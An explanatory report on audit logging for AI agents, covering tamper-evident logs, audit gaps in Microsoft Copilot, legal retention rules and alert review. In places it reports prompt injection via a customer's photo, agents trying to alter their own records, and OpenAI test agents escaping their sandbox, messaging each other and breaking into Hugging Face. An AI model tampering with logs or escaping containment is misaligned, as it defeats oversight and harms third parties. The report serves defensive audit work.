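A fingerprint matches only an exact copy of a file. If the shop's support system saves the lamp photo again at a lower quality, the fingerprint no longer matches, so the shop must keep the original file.

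Sharif's statement that nobody can reverse a fingerprint to recover the content is true of a long letter but not of a short entry in a known format. For example, a refund request with a four-digit order number and an amount of up to 1,000 euros, counted in cents, has 10,000 × 100,000 possible versions, or one billion. An ordinary computer can compute the fingerprint of every one in minutes and see which matches. Adding a secret random value to the request before computing the fingerprint prevents this.

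Some details should still be readable in the log. The Agent Audit Trail replaces the details of every tool call with a fingerprint, and nobody can work out from the fingerprints how much an agent paid in a week. In Sharif's example, the £500 appears only in an optional field for an action's estimated cost, and the recipient doesn't appear in readable form. A log entry for a refund should show the amount, the order number and the destination in readable form.

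The log would reveal an instruction hidden in the customer's photo only if it recorded full content. But a full-content log also collects home addresses, card numbers and sometimes keys. AWS advises companies to remove personal data before they write the log, because once the data is in the log, everyone who reads it becomes a data protection concern. Sharif computes a fingerprint of the original before anything is removed, so the company can still verify a copy if one survives.

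Content takes up far more space than the records themselves. Sharif estimates that an agent writing 10,000 records a day needs about 4 to 7 gigabytes of storage a year. If 1,000 customers a day each attach a 2-megabyte photo, the photos alone take up 730 gigabytes a year.

For most agents, it is best to keep metadata and fingerprints in the audit trail and the full content in a separate store that fewer people can open. Kühlewind and Birkholz, Ojewale and colleagues, and Sharif all recommend some version of this. Microsoft does something similar with Copilot, but without the fingerprints.

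### The model's account of itself

Many models produce a reasoning trace, the text they write while working towards an answer or action. A logged trace may not be the true explanation for what the agent did, even if it looks like one. For the lamp, it might read: "The photo shows a cracked base, and this customer has had no earlier refunds."

The log should store that sentence as the model's statement, separately from the facts that other systems recorded. The shop knows from its order database that the customer paid 260 euros, and from the payment service's receipt that the money was transferred. It knows about the earlier refunds only from what the model wrote.

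Keeping the trace separate from the database records lets an investigator compare them. If the trace describes a check for earlier refunds but the database has no record of one, either the statement is false or a record is missing. If the shop's software had copied the statement into a field as "earlier refunds: none", nobody would have noticed the discrepancy.

Sharif's worked example blurs this distinction. A gateway independent of the agent writes all six records, so they look equally reliable. The record of the decision to pay includes a confidence score of 0.97 and a count of two alternatives considered. The gateway can observe requests passing through it, but it can only have got these figures from the agent. AWS's field list also puts the reason for a decision beside the outcome without marking the difference. The shop can avoid the problem by labelling each entry with its source,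 such as the gate, the database, the payment service, a member of staff or the model.

The trace is still worth keeping if the supplier provides it. It may include plans that the agent considered and rejected, or repeat a phrase from a customer's message just before the refund, which gives an investigator a lead. But what a model writes doesn't always match the process that produced its answer. And an audit trail, as Ojewale and colleagues point out, establishes the order of events but not their causes. It can prove that the agent read a hidden instruction before proposing the refund, but not that the agent would have refused the refund without it.

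## Keeping the log complete and detecting changes to it

An audit trail shows the true order of events only if no record is missing or altered. A log can fail in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| Failure | Example at the online shop | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An event never recorded | An employee pays a refund by hand with the payment key, and no program logs it | Planted test events; comparison with another system's records |
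| A record lost | Two programs write to the log at the same moment, and one record disappears | Acknowledged writes; sequence numbers |
| A record altered | Someone changes a refund of 260 euros to 160 | Hash chains, with checkpoints kept elsewhere |

### Files that Copilot read without a trace

When Copilot reads a file to answer a question, the audit record should list that file in a field that Microsoft calls AccessedResources. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the record listing it. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman writes that he found the gap by chance while testing a product that relies on the log. Users could also cause it deliberately, so an employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files through Copilot without leaving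 a record of which ones.

Korman reported the problem to Microsoft immediately. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, and Microsoft set the full fix for 17 August. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a later test in which the file names appeared as they should. But on 14 August, Microsoft told Korman that it did not plan to notify customers. It also declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track a known flaw. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, the security researcher Michael Bargury had shown the same problem at a conference in August 2024, so the gap may have lasted a year or more.

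Microsoft argued against a CVE number because the fix would reach customers automatically, leaving them nothing to install. But customers did have old records to reconsider, because if a record listed no file, Copilot might have read none, or it might have read one without recording it. A company that had cleared a departing employee based on such records had no reason to look again. Customers who read Korman's article learned of the flaw, but still couldn't find out which files were missing from their own logs. Microsoft had been more open before, when it told customers in *AccessedResources field populated in Purview for Meeting Copilot Interactions*, a notice about a March 2024 update, that the same field had been empty for Copilot in meetings.

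### Planting test events

A company can look for gaps like this by doing something that should leave a record and then checking that the record exists. To test Copilot, the company could create a harmless file, request a summary in twenty different ways, and check that all twenty records list the file. The gap affected only some requests, so a single test might well have missed it.

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test of this kind on Microsoft's tool for building agents. In August 2025, Datadog's researchers created an agent, changed its sign-in and logging settings, shared it and published it. After 24 hours, which they allowed because records can arrive late, the log contained the agent's creation but none of the four later actions, although Microsoft's documentation listed them all as logged. An attacker with permission to edit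 an agent could have removed its sign-in requirement, switched off the recording of conversations and extracted its data as an anonymous visitor without any of these steps appearing in the log.

Microsoft reproduced the fault and fixed it by 5 October, and Datadog confirmed that all four events were appearing. In November, the two events for sign-in and logging settings stopped again. By March 2026 they were still appearing inconsistently, and Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the problem. A company should therefore repeat its tests on a schedule and after every update. The online shop could refund one euro on a test order each night and raise an alarm if any expected record is missing by morning.

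### Comparing the log with somebody else's

Planted events reveal gaps only in the actions someone thought to test. Comparing the log with another system's records also covers real events. The auditor's check of the gate's decisions against the payment service's statement can also test the log. If a payment has no log record, the log may be incomplete. If a log record has no matching payment, either the payment failed or the entry is false.

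The natural way to check Copilot's log for gaps is to compare it with the file store's own log. If the store recorded that Copilot's service read a salary file at 10:14, but no Copilot record listed that file, Copilot's log would be incomplete. Microsoft's customers couldn't rely on this check because, as Pistachio notes, a file read through Copilot is designed to appear only as a Copilot interaction, never as an ordinary file access by the user. Korman considers this correct, since the user didn't open the file directly. The store could still log the read under Copilot's own name, which would give investigators a second record without attributing the read to the user.

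*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which an agent's log has all valid signatures but shows three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its log didn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. Giving the agent an account that nobody else can use would rule out the last explanation.

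Zhao also proves, under a simple model, that nobody can establish that a log is complete using only records that the agent and its team wrote. The agent could have taken one more action and left it out, and the log would look the same. An auditor who wants to confirm that a person approved every email therefore needs an outside record that would have shown any email sent without approval.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied harnesses, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools and usually writes the log as well. None of the 16 agent frameworks it examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records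 lacked calls that the model had made, with no visible sign that anything was missing.

The researchers then put a second recorder outside the harness to log all traffic with the model, every program that started and every file that changed. They set the rules for comparing the two records before testing the method on 84 new runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. On the unaltered records, it raised no false alarms and found only real calls that SWE-agent had dropped. In a separate test, without a second record to compare, the most reliable AI model noticed 49 per cent of alterations, and groups of three people, deciding by majority, noticed 37 per cent.

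A second record needs about 1.08 times the storage of the records it checks, although the researchers' version took 2.78 times because it kept every rewrite of a file. The second record has to cover effects as well as messages. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result, so the recorded traffic also showed a pass. The recorder detected this in all 11 cases because it had separately logged the test program's exit code.

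### Records lost when programs write at once

Jing's system, which stopped most disguised attacks in the tests described earlier, writes every decision to a single log file. It recorded every step when one program wrote to the file at a time, but records disappeared when several wrote at once.

| Programs writing at once | Share of records lost | Missing from 10,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 966 |
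| 4 | 21.93% | 2,193 |
| 8 | 31.32% | 3,132 |

This can happen when two programs find the end of the file in the same place and both write there, so one record overwrites the other. Jing also found 12 torn lines, which contained only pieces of records. The software that read the log skipped damaged lines without warning, so nobody would have known about them without a separate check to count them.

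The rates come from one program on one computer, and a database designed for simultaneous writing should do much better. But a shop that starts with a plain log file could easily have the same fault, and a test with one customer at a time wouldn't reveal it. The shop should test its log with as many simultaneous conversations as it expects on its busiest day.

In Jing's repair, a lock lets only one program write at a time, and the program writes each record in a single operation, then waits until the operating system has put it on disk. This cut the loss to zero with up to eight writers, in five repetitions of each test, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

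Acknowledged writes apply the same idea across a network. The executor sends a record to the log store, keeps its own copy until the store confirms that it has saved the record, and resends it if no confirmation arrives. Before releasing a payment, the executor should also wait for confirmation that the store has saved the approval. If the log store fails, all refunds stop, which is inconvenient but better than paying without a record. Order look-ups can continue, and the executor can send their records later.

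Sequence numbers show which records are missing. If the store holds the executor's records 4,116 and 4,118 but not 4,117, then 4,117 is lost. The executor has to number each record before sending it, because if the store numbered records on arrival, a lost record would leave no gap. The store can also use the numbers to discard duplicates. Records missing from the end of the sequence leave no gap, so each program should report its latest number every few minutes, even when nothing has happened.

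Investigators also need to know about any gaps in a log before they draw conclusions from it. In another part of Zhao's case, nobody can find the approval for an email, and the approval log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its storage. The approval may have existed, so Zhao treats the lost log as a fault in itself and leaves open whether the email broke the rules.

### A chain of three refunds

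A hash chain makes tampering with a log detectable. The system computes a fingerprint for each record from the record's content and the previous record's fingerprint. The software library from Ojewale and colleagues starts its hash chain from a fixed value, and its checker recomputes the whole chain and reports the first mismatch.

In a toy version, the logging system calculates each fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the refund in euros and keeping the last three digits. The starting value is 1.

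| Record | Refund | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 euros | 1 × 7 + 80 = 87 | 087 |
| 2 | 260 euros | 87 × 7 + 260 = 869 | 869 |
| 3 | 45 euros | 869 × 7 + 45 = 6,128 | 128 |

Suppose an intruder changes the second refund to 160 euros. The checker computes 87 × 7 + 160 = 769, finds 869 in the log and reports a mismatch at record 2. If the intruder also replaces 869 with 769, the third calculation becomes 769 × 7 + 45 = 5,428. The third fingerprint should then be 428, but the log still has 128, so the checker reports a mismatch at record 3.

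The toy formula is easy to cheat because a refund of 1,260 euros gives the same fingerprint as one of 260. Real systems use a formula such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same fingerprint.

The authorization system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) combines the chain with sequence numbers, so its checker can tell a missing record from an altered one. The system stores each request's encrypted content separately and includes a fingerprint of that content in the chain, so the company can erase a customer's message without breaking the chain. It also records the erasure.

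A chain alone doesn't expose changes made by someone who controls the whole log. In the toy example, the intruder only has to change the last fingerprint to 428, and everything matches again. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI agents' genetic designs, acknowledges that the system's log has this weakness. An intruder could also delete the newest records, because the first part of a valid chain is a valid chain too. Keeping the latest fingerprint and the number of records somewhere the intruder can't reach makes both changes detectable. In the example, anyone who had noted "3 records, 128" would notice either one.

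### Making the chain harder to rebuild

One way to hinder the intruder is to include a secret key in the fingerprint calculation. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 attempts to tamper with such a log, 100 each of five kinds, including deleting, reordering and forging records. The checker detected all of them, which is mathematically expected as long as the intruder doesn't have the key. But checking the chain requires the same key, so anyone able to do it could also forge the chain.

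Digital signatures, like those on finished models, avoid that problem because anyone can check one with a public key. An auditor can then verify the log without being able to forge it. Whoever controls the private key can still sign a false history, so the log's administrators shouldn't be able to use that key.

A Merkle tree lets someone check one record without seeing the rest. The system computes a fingerprint for every record in a batch, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until only one, the root, is left. Changing any record changes the root. To prove that the lamp refund is in a batch of 1,024 records, the shop needs to show only that record and ten fingerprints.

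The root is also a convenient checkpoint, a fingerprint that the company publishes or deposits with someone else. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured what each layer adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 records at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed both changes to the final record, which has no later record to expose them. Merkle trees caught those as well. Neither method caught a fork, in which an operator keeps two complete histories and shows them to different auditors, because each history is consistent by itself. Only the published checkpoints exposed the false one.

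The figures in this table come from their prototype.

| Measure | Cost | What someone could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | About 48 millionths of a second per record, against 20 for a plain log | Rebuild the chain, with control of the whole log |
| Signatures | A private key to protect | Sign a false history, with the key |
| Merkle tree | 35 more bytes per record, and a pause of about 4 thousandths of a second for each batch of 100 | Show different auditors different histories |
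| Published checkpoints | About $2.30 per 100,000 records on a low-cost blockchain network | Rewrite records made since the last checkpoint |
| Full outside copy | A second store, with a second set of private data to protect | Change records before they reach the copy |

More frequent checkpoints leave less time for tampering but cost more. At one record a second, a checkpoint every 100 records leaves up to 100 seconds of records exposed. A checkpoint every 10 records cuts this to 10 seconds but raises the cost to about $23. On Ethereum's main network, even the 100-record schedule would cost $6,885. Few companies need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend one for disputes between organizations that haven't agreed on a neutral party to hold the checkpoints. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient.

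A checkpoint can show that the log has changed, but it can't restore the original record. If someone changes 260 euros to 160, the shop needs a full copy to recover the true figure.

None of these methods can prove that the original entry was true. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a fingerprint stored externally shows that a record existed in a certain form by a certain time and hasn't changed since. If the executor paid 260 euros and logged 160, the chain would protect the wrong amount. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to aider, a coding tool. They made the tool leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check every time, while comparison with the outside record exposed all 28. After a break-in, the chain can still protect earlier records, but the intruder can add false ones that pass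 every check.

### Who may write to the stored log

The agent shouldn't be able to write to the stored log, because anyone who tricks the agent can use whatever access it has. An agent may also interfere with its records even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI found that its agents sometimes tried to alter their own message records, though none of the attempts it observed affected the copies its monitors read.

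The agent's administrators shouldn't have write access to the log either, because they could delete the records of their own changes. For the same reason, the people who run access control shouldn't run the audit function.

The shop can instead have the gate and the executor send their records to a separate log service, which lets them add records but not change or delete any. A security team runs the service and has no control over the agent. Write-once storage prevents anyone, including that team, from deleting records until a set date, and someone outside the company holds the checkpoints. Dai and colleagues enforced a similar separation in their 84 test runs. The two parts of the outside recorder used separate database accounts, and the harness could reach the model only through a relay that logged the traffic. No attempt to make an outside connection by another route succeeded.

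Outsiders still have to trust the company if it holds every copy of the log. A customer who disputes a refund can ask for the payment service's record, which the shop can't edit. The model's supplier may also have a record. Dai and colleagues retrieved the supplier's copies of all 708 model calls from those runs, and every one matched their own record exactly. Outside records are especially useful for a one-person shop, where the owner alone administers the agent, the gate and the log.

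## What the law requires and how long to keep logs

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires logging only for high-risk systems. These are AI systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, border control and biometric identification, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The online shop's refund agent is in neither group, so the Act sets no logging requirements for it. But if the shop also used an agent to rank applicants for support desk jobs, that agent would normally count as high-risk.

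### Logging duties in the AI Act

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's current wording, with the changes of July 2026 marked. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If the shop bought its hiring agent from a software company, that company would be the provider and the shop the deployer.

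| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Where relevant, tell the deployer how to collect, store and interpret the logs |
| 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
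| 21 | Provider | Give an authority access to those logs on a reasoned request |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, and keep the logs under its own control for at least six months |

Article 12 requires the log to record events that help people identify when the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or when someone has substantially modified it. The log must also cover events that help the provider monitor the system after selling it and help the deployer monitor it in daily use. For the hiring agent, this would probably mean recording each ranking and any changes to the prompt or the model.

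The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which is recognizing people at a distance, for example by comparing faces from a station's cameras with a watch list. The log must record at least when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

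The minimum list covers only input that produced a match. An investigator can therefore examine a false match, but may have no image to work from if the system failed to recognize someone on the watch list. The advantage is that the station doesn't have to store every passenger's face.

### What the Act leaves open

For all other high-risk systems, Article 12 states the purposes of logging but doesn't list the fields to record. A provider could record much less than the log fields listed earlier and still argue that it complies. Article 12 also doesn't require hash chains, outside copies or tests for missing records. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use or performance, but it doesn't mention an administrator who edits the log.

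Each company must keep its logs for at least six months, and for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, which could be much longer. For example, if a rejected applicant has a year to bring a discrimination claim, the company would have difficulty justifying deleting the record of the ranking after six months.

The words "under their control" could also cause trouble when a supplier runs the hiring agent on its own servers, because the shop may then hold no logs. Article 19 requires the supplier to keep them, but the shop still has to monitor the system and may need the records in a dispute. The contract should state who stores which logs and how quickly the other party can get them.

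It is also unclear whether an applicant's full CV, kept in a separate store, is part of the log. If it is, the six-month minimum applies to the CV as well as the metadata. The Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 12 and 26, and these may settle the question. Until then, the cautious reading is that the log includes any text an investigator needs to understand a high-risk decision.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

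No company has to meet these logging duties yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, postponed them.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring agent that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore run for years without these logging duties. Suppliers often replace the language models in their systems, so it will matter a great deal whether a replacement counts as a significant design change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

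The regulation moved AI in machinery out of the part of the Act that imposes these duties directly. The Commission must add equivalent requirements, including those on keeping logs, to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. Two of these standards concern logging. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes common logging capabilities and a model for organizing the information. It had reached its final draft by 5 June 2026, when Smith (2026) explained in *Two standards, one architecture* how it fits with its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1.

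The European standard builds on the international one and connects it to the Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent out the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment in May. It covers log storage, retention and protection, privacy, and how to continually reassess which events to record. The German engineering association VDE notes that the draft separates changes inside the system, such as its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as its users or environment. For the hiring agent, a new model would be an internal change, and a sudden rise in applications from another country would be an external one.

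In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have key standards for the Act ready by the end of 2026. The catalogue entry for the logging standard, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), now gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard after publication and, if satisfied, has its reference published in the Official Journal. Following the standard creates a presumption of conformity only after that second publication. Authorities then assume the company meets the matching legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise. Following ISO/IEC 24970 alone wouldn't create this presumption.

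### The American control catalogue

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls. US federal agencies must use it, and many companies choose to. It groups the controls into families, including AC for access control and AU for audit and accountability. The AC family includes least privilege and segregation of duties, which are among the controls that matter most for an agent.

| Control | What it requires | At the online shop |
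|---|---|---|
| AC-2, account management | Approval, review and timely removal of accounts | The agent's account closes when the shop retires the agent |
| AC-3, access enforcement | The system itself enforces approved permissions | The gate enforces the 200-euro limit |
| AU-2, event logging | The organization chooses which events to log and explains why they are enough for an investigation | The list includes refusals and prompt changes |
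| AU-3, content of records | Type of event, time, place, source, outcome and the identities involved | Each refund names the agent, the customer and the approver |
| AU-5, response to logging failures | An alert to named people, and an action chosen beforehand | Refunds stop if the log store fails |
| AU-9, protection of audit information | No unauthorized reading, changing or deleting of logs | The agent's administrators can't edit the log |
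| AU-11, retention | Records kept for a period that the organization sets | The shop has to choose the period itself |

AU-3 is more concrete than Article 12 of the AI Act, but it doesn't mention a model's version or the authority delegated to an agent. An organization can add such fields under an optional extension of the control. AU-11 doesn't specify how many months to keep logs, so a company can't take its retention period from the catalogue.

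NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI through overlays, which select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system. It announced the project in August 2025 with a concept paper that covered AI agents among other systems (Waters, 2025, *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*). NIST's discussion outline from January 2026, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, covers predictive AI, meaning models that score or classify, so it is more relevant to a hiring agent that ranks applicants than to an agent that pays refunds. The next entry on the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, is from October and only records a name change.

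NIST may also revise SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs, to cover events in a model's life cycle and evidence for investigations, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. For now, companies have to work out for themselves how to apply general controls to their agents.

### How long other rules require

Some industries already have retention rules, which depend on the data or the business involved and apply whether or not an AI system created the record.

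| Rule | Records covered | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatically generated logs of high-risk systems | Six months |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1, the payment card industry's security standard | Audit logs of systems that handle card data | 12 months, with the latest three immediately available |
| HIPAA Security Rule, for US health providers and insurers | Security policies and other required security documentation | Six years |
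| SEC Rule 17a-4, for US securities brokers and dealers | Business records, including trades and communications | Three or six years for most records, with the first two easily accessible |

The card standard is the most likely to affect the shop. If the shop's own systems handle card numbers, the shop must keep their logs for a year, even though the AI Act doesn't apply to the refund agent. If the shop leaves the card numbers with the payment service, the standard covers fewer systems.

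The HIPAA rule's retention clause doesn't mention system logs, so a hospital that keeps all its logs for six years is reading the clause cautiously. The securities rule also requires firms to keep electronic records either in write-once storage or in a system that records every change and deletion, along with the time and the person responsible.

Banks and other financial institutions in the EU must keep the logs of high-risk systems as part of the records that financial services law already requires. That law may therefore determine how long a bank has to keep the logs of its credit-scoring system.

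### Why data protection pushes the other way

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organization keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, but it doesn't specify a number of days. A support log full of names, addresses and complaints is personal data. A metadata record that names only "customer 3107" is too, because the shop can look up who that is, so the time limit applies to both.

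The AI Act doesn't override these rules. Both six-month clauses apply unless other EU or national law, in particular "Union law on the protection of personal data", provides otherwise. This is somewhat circular, because the GDPR allows storage for as long as necessary, and a legal duty to keep logs for six months is a good reason to consider six months necessary. That argument is strongest for records that are clearly needed for an investigation. It is weaker for an applicant's entire CV if a few fields and a fingerprint would do, and much weaker for anything a company keeps "just in case" after the required period ends.

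A company should write down a purpose for each type of record and delete the record when that purpose ends. In write-once storage, a three-year lock would prevent the company from deleting personal data after six months, so each record's lock should expire on the day its purpose ends.

### Storing two million actions a day

If a large company's agents take 2 million actions a day, they produce 366 million records over 183 days, or about six months. If each record has 4 kilobytes of metadata, and the full content of each action takes another 60 kilobytes, the company needs about 1.5 terabytes for the metadata and 22 terabytes for the content.

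| What it stores | Calculation | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 366 million × 4 kilobytes | About 1.5 terabytes |
| Full content | 366 million × 60 kilobytes | About 22 terabytes |

At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing the metadata would cost about $29 a month and storing the content about $440. Search indexing software and backup copies would add to this, but a company of this size could easily afford to keep everything. The main reason to delete content early is that it contains private data.

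### Keeping metadata longer than content

Keeping logs for months is useful because companies often learn about incidents late. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, lists incidents with AI agents that became known or were confirmed after 72 days, 84 days and about four months. Parnes co-founded a security company, and three cases don't establish a typical delay, but they show that 30 days of logs can be too little. The gap in Copilot's records may have lasted a year or more, so even six months of logs might not have covered all of it.

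A reasonable plan is to keep the small, less revealing records longest. The periods below are judgements, except where the table marks a legal minimum.

| Record | Refund agent | Hiring agent, once the AI Act's duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Full content | 90 days | Six months, the legal minimum if the content counts as part of the log |
| Metadata and fingerprints | 12 months | 12 months, or longer if applicants have longer to bring a claim |
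| Old prompts, rules and permissions | As long as any record refers to them | The same, and ten years for the provider's technical documentation |
| Anything under a hold | Until the investigation or dispute ends | The same |

For the refund agent, keeping content for 90 days would have covered Parnes's two shorter delays but not the four-month one. After four months, the shop would have only metadata and fingerprints, and unless somebody had kept a copy of the customer's message, the shop could not find out whether it contained a hidden instruction. A shop that considers this risk too great should keep content longer and restrict who can open it.

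If the large company used the refund agent's retention periods, it would store about 10.8 terabytes of content and 2.9 terabytes of metadata, or 13.7 terabytes in total. Keeping everything for 12 months would take about 46.7 terabytes.

When the shop deletes its oldest records, it has to keep the fingerprint of the last one it deletes so that the hash chain doesn't break. In the toy chain of three refunds, it could delete the first refund and keep only its fingerprint, 87. The checker would still compute 87 × 7 + 260 = 869 for the second refund and find that it matches.

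### Stopping deletion when an incident opens

A hold suspends deletion of records that may be relevant to an incident. Suppose the shop learns of a suspicious refund 84 days after it happened. If staff spend a week deciding whether the incident is serious, the customer's message will be 91 days old, and the system will have deleted it. The security team should therefore be able to place a hold as soon as it suspects a problem, and narrow it later.

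The hold should cover the affected conversations, the agent's other actions around that time, and the prompts and permissions then in use. For the large company, two weeks of full content would take about 1.7 terabytes. The agent's administrators should not control the hold or the log, and the log should record who placed the hold and why.

Sometimes an outside authority imposes a hold, as courts have done with chat logs. Under the July regulation, the European Union's AI Office can order an operator under its supervision to keep all data the Office considers necessary to check compliance with the AI Act, and can fine the operator for disobeying. The Office has five years from an infringement to impose penalties, so it could issue an order long after the operator has lawfully deleted its logs.

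A hold also needs an owner and a review date. If nobody lifts it when the case closes, the shop will keep customers' messages indefinitely without a valid reason under data-protection law.

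## Reviewing logs and reconstructing an incident

A company can place a hold only once somebody suspects a problem, and that requires somebody to read the log. The online shop therefore needs a routine that specifies in advance which events raise an alarm, who reviews the rest and how quickly, and who may stop the agent.

### A routine for the refund agent

| Event | Who reviews it | How soon | What the reviewer may do |
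|---|---|---|---|
| A payment with no matching approval, a new administrator account, or logging switched off | Security staff on duty, day or night | 15 minutes | Stop the agent and cancel its credentials |
| One customer trying many strangers' order numbers, or refunds at three times the usual rate | Security staff on duty | One hour | Stop the agent and cancel its credentials |
| A change to the prompt, permissions or refund rules | Someone outside the team that runs the agent | Next working day | Reverse the change |
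| 20 ordinary refunds, chosen at random each day | Support staff who approved none of them | One week | Correct a refund and report any pattern |

These times are judgements, and a bank would want shorter ones. A payment over the limit without an approval should never happen in normal work, so the shop can reasonably wake somebody every time. A burst of refunds, however, may only mean that a delivery van crashed.

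Checking random samples is a good way to find common faults but a poor way to find rare attacks. If 5 per cent of refunds are wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 a day has a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrong refund on the first day (1 − 0.95^20) and will almost certainly see one within a week. If one refund in 10,000 results from a hidden instruction, the same reviewer will take about 500 days, on average, to come across one.

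The person on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking its owner, who may be asleep or reluctant. Stopping it needs no second approval, because an unnecessary stop only makes customers wait for staff, but restarting it should require one. Writing for SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, someone who co-wrote an industry post-mortem on the incident described below lists two related measures: a named human owner for every agent, and shutdown authority agreed in advance.

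### Two thousand false alarms a day

The shop can read every alarm, but a large company may not be able to. Suppose its agents take 2 million actions a day, of which 20 are harmful, and an automated detector catches 18 of the 20. If the detector also raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of harmless actions, it produces about 2,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At five minutes each, a day's alarms take 168 hours to review, which is enough work to fill eight-hour shifts for 21 people.

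| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 200 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 20 | 47% |

Even a detector that sounds very accurate can therefore produce more false alarms than reviewers can handle. In Anthropic's test, Claude Code's automated check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions, which would mean 8,000 a day at this volume. The company can make its detector less sensitive, but the detector will then miss more of the 20 harmful actions.

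Combining alarms works better. If the 2,000 false alarms come from 150 jobs, grouping them by trace ID leaves 150 cases to read. The company could also wake someone only if two different detectors flag the same action. If each has a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate and their errors are unrelated, both will wrongly flag about one harmless action in a million, or two a day. If each catches 90 per cent of harmful actions, both will catch about 16 of the 20. In practice their errors are often related, because a product launch can make an agent's volume and destinations look unusual at the same time.

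### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, day by day

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what they could do. They were supposed to have no internet access and to get software packages only from an internal store. Both companies had logs and alarms. Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

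| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to OpenAI's package store, the first known case |
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving messages for each other in the store. One agent uses a Hugging Face user's token that was already public |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet. Around this time, an internal OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
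| 26 June | Agents obtain administrator credentials for the store |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The store fails under the agents' activity. Responders find an unauthorized account, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild the service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
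| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual identity-related activity |
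| 20 July | The two companies link their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

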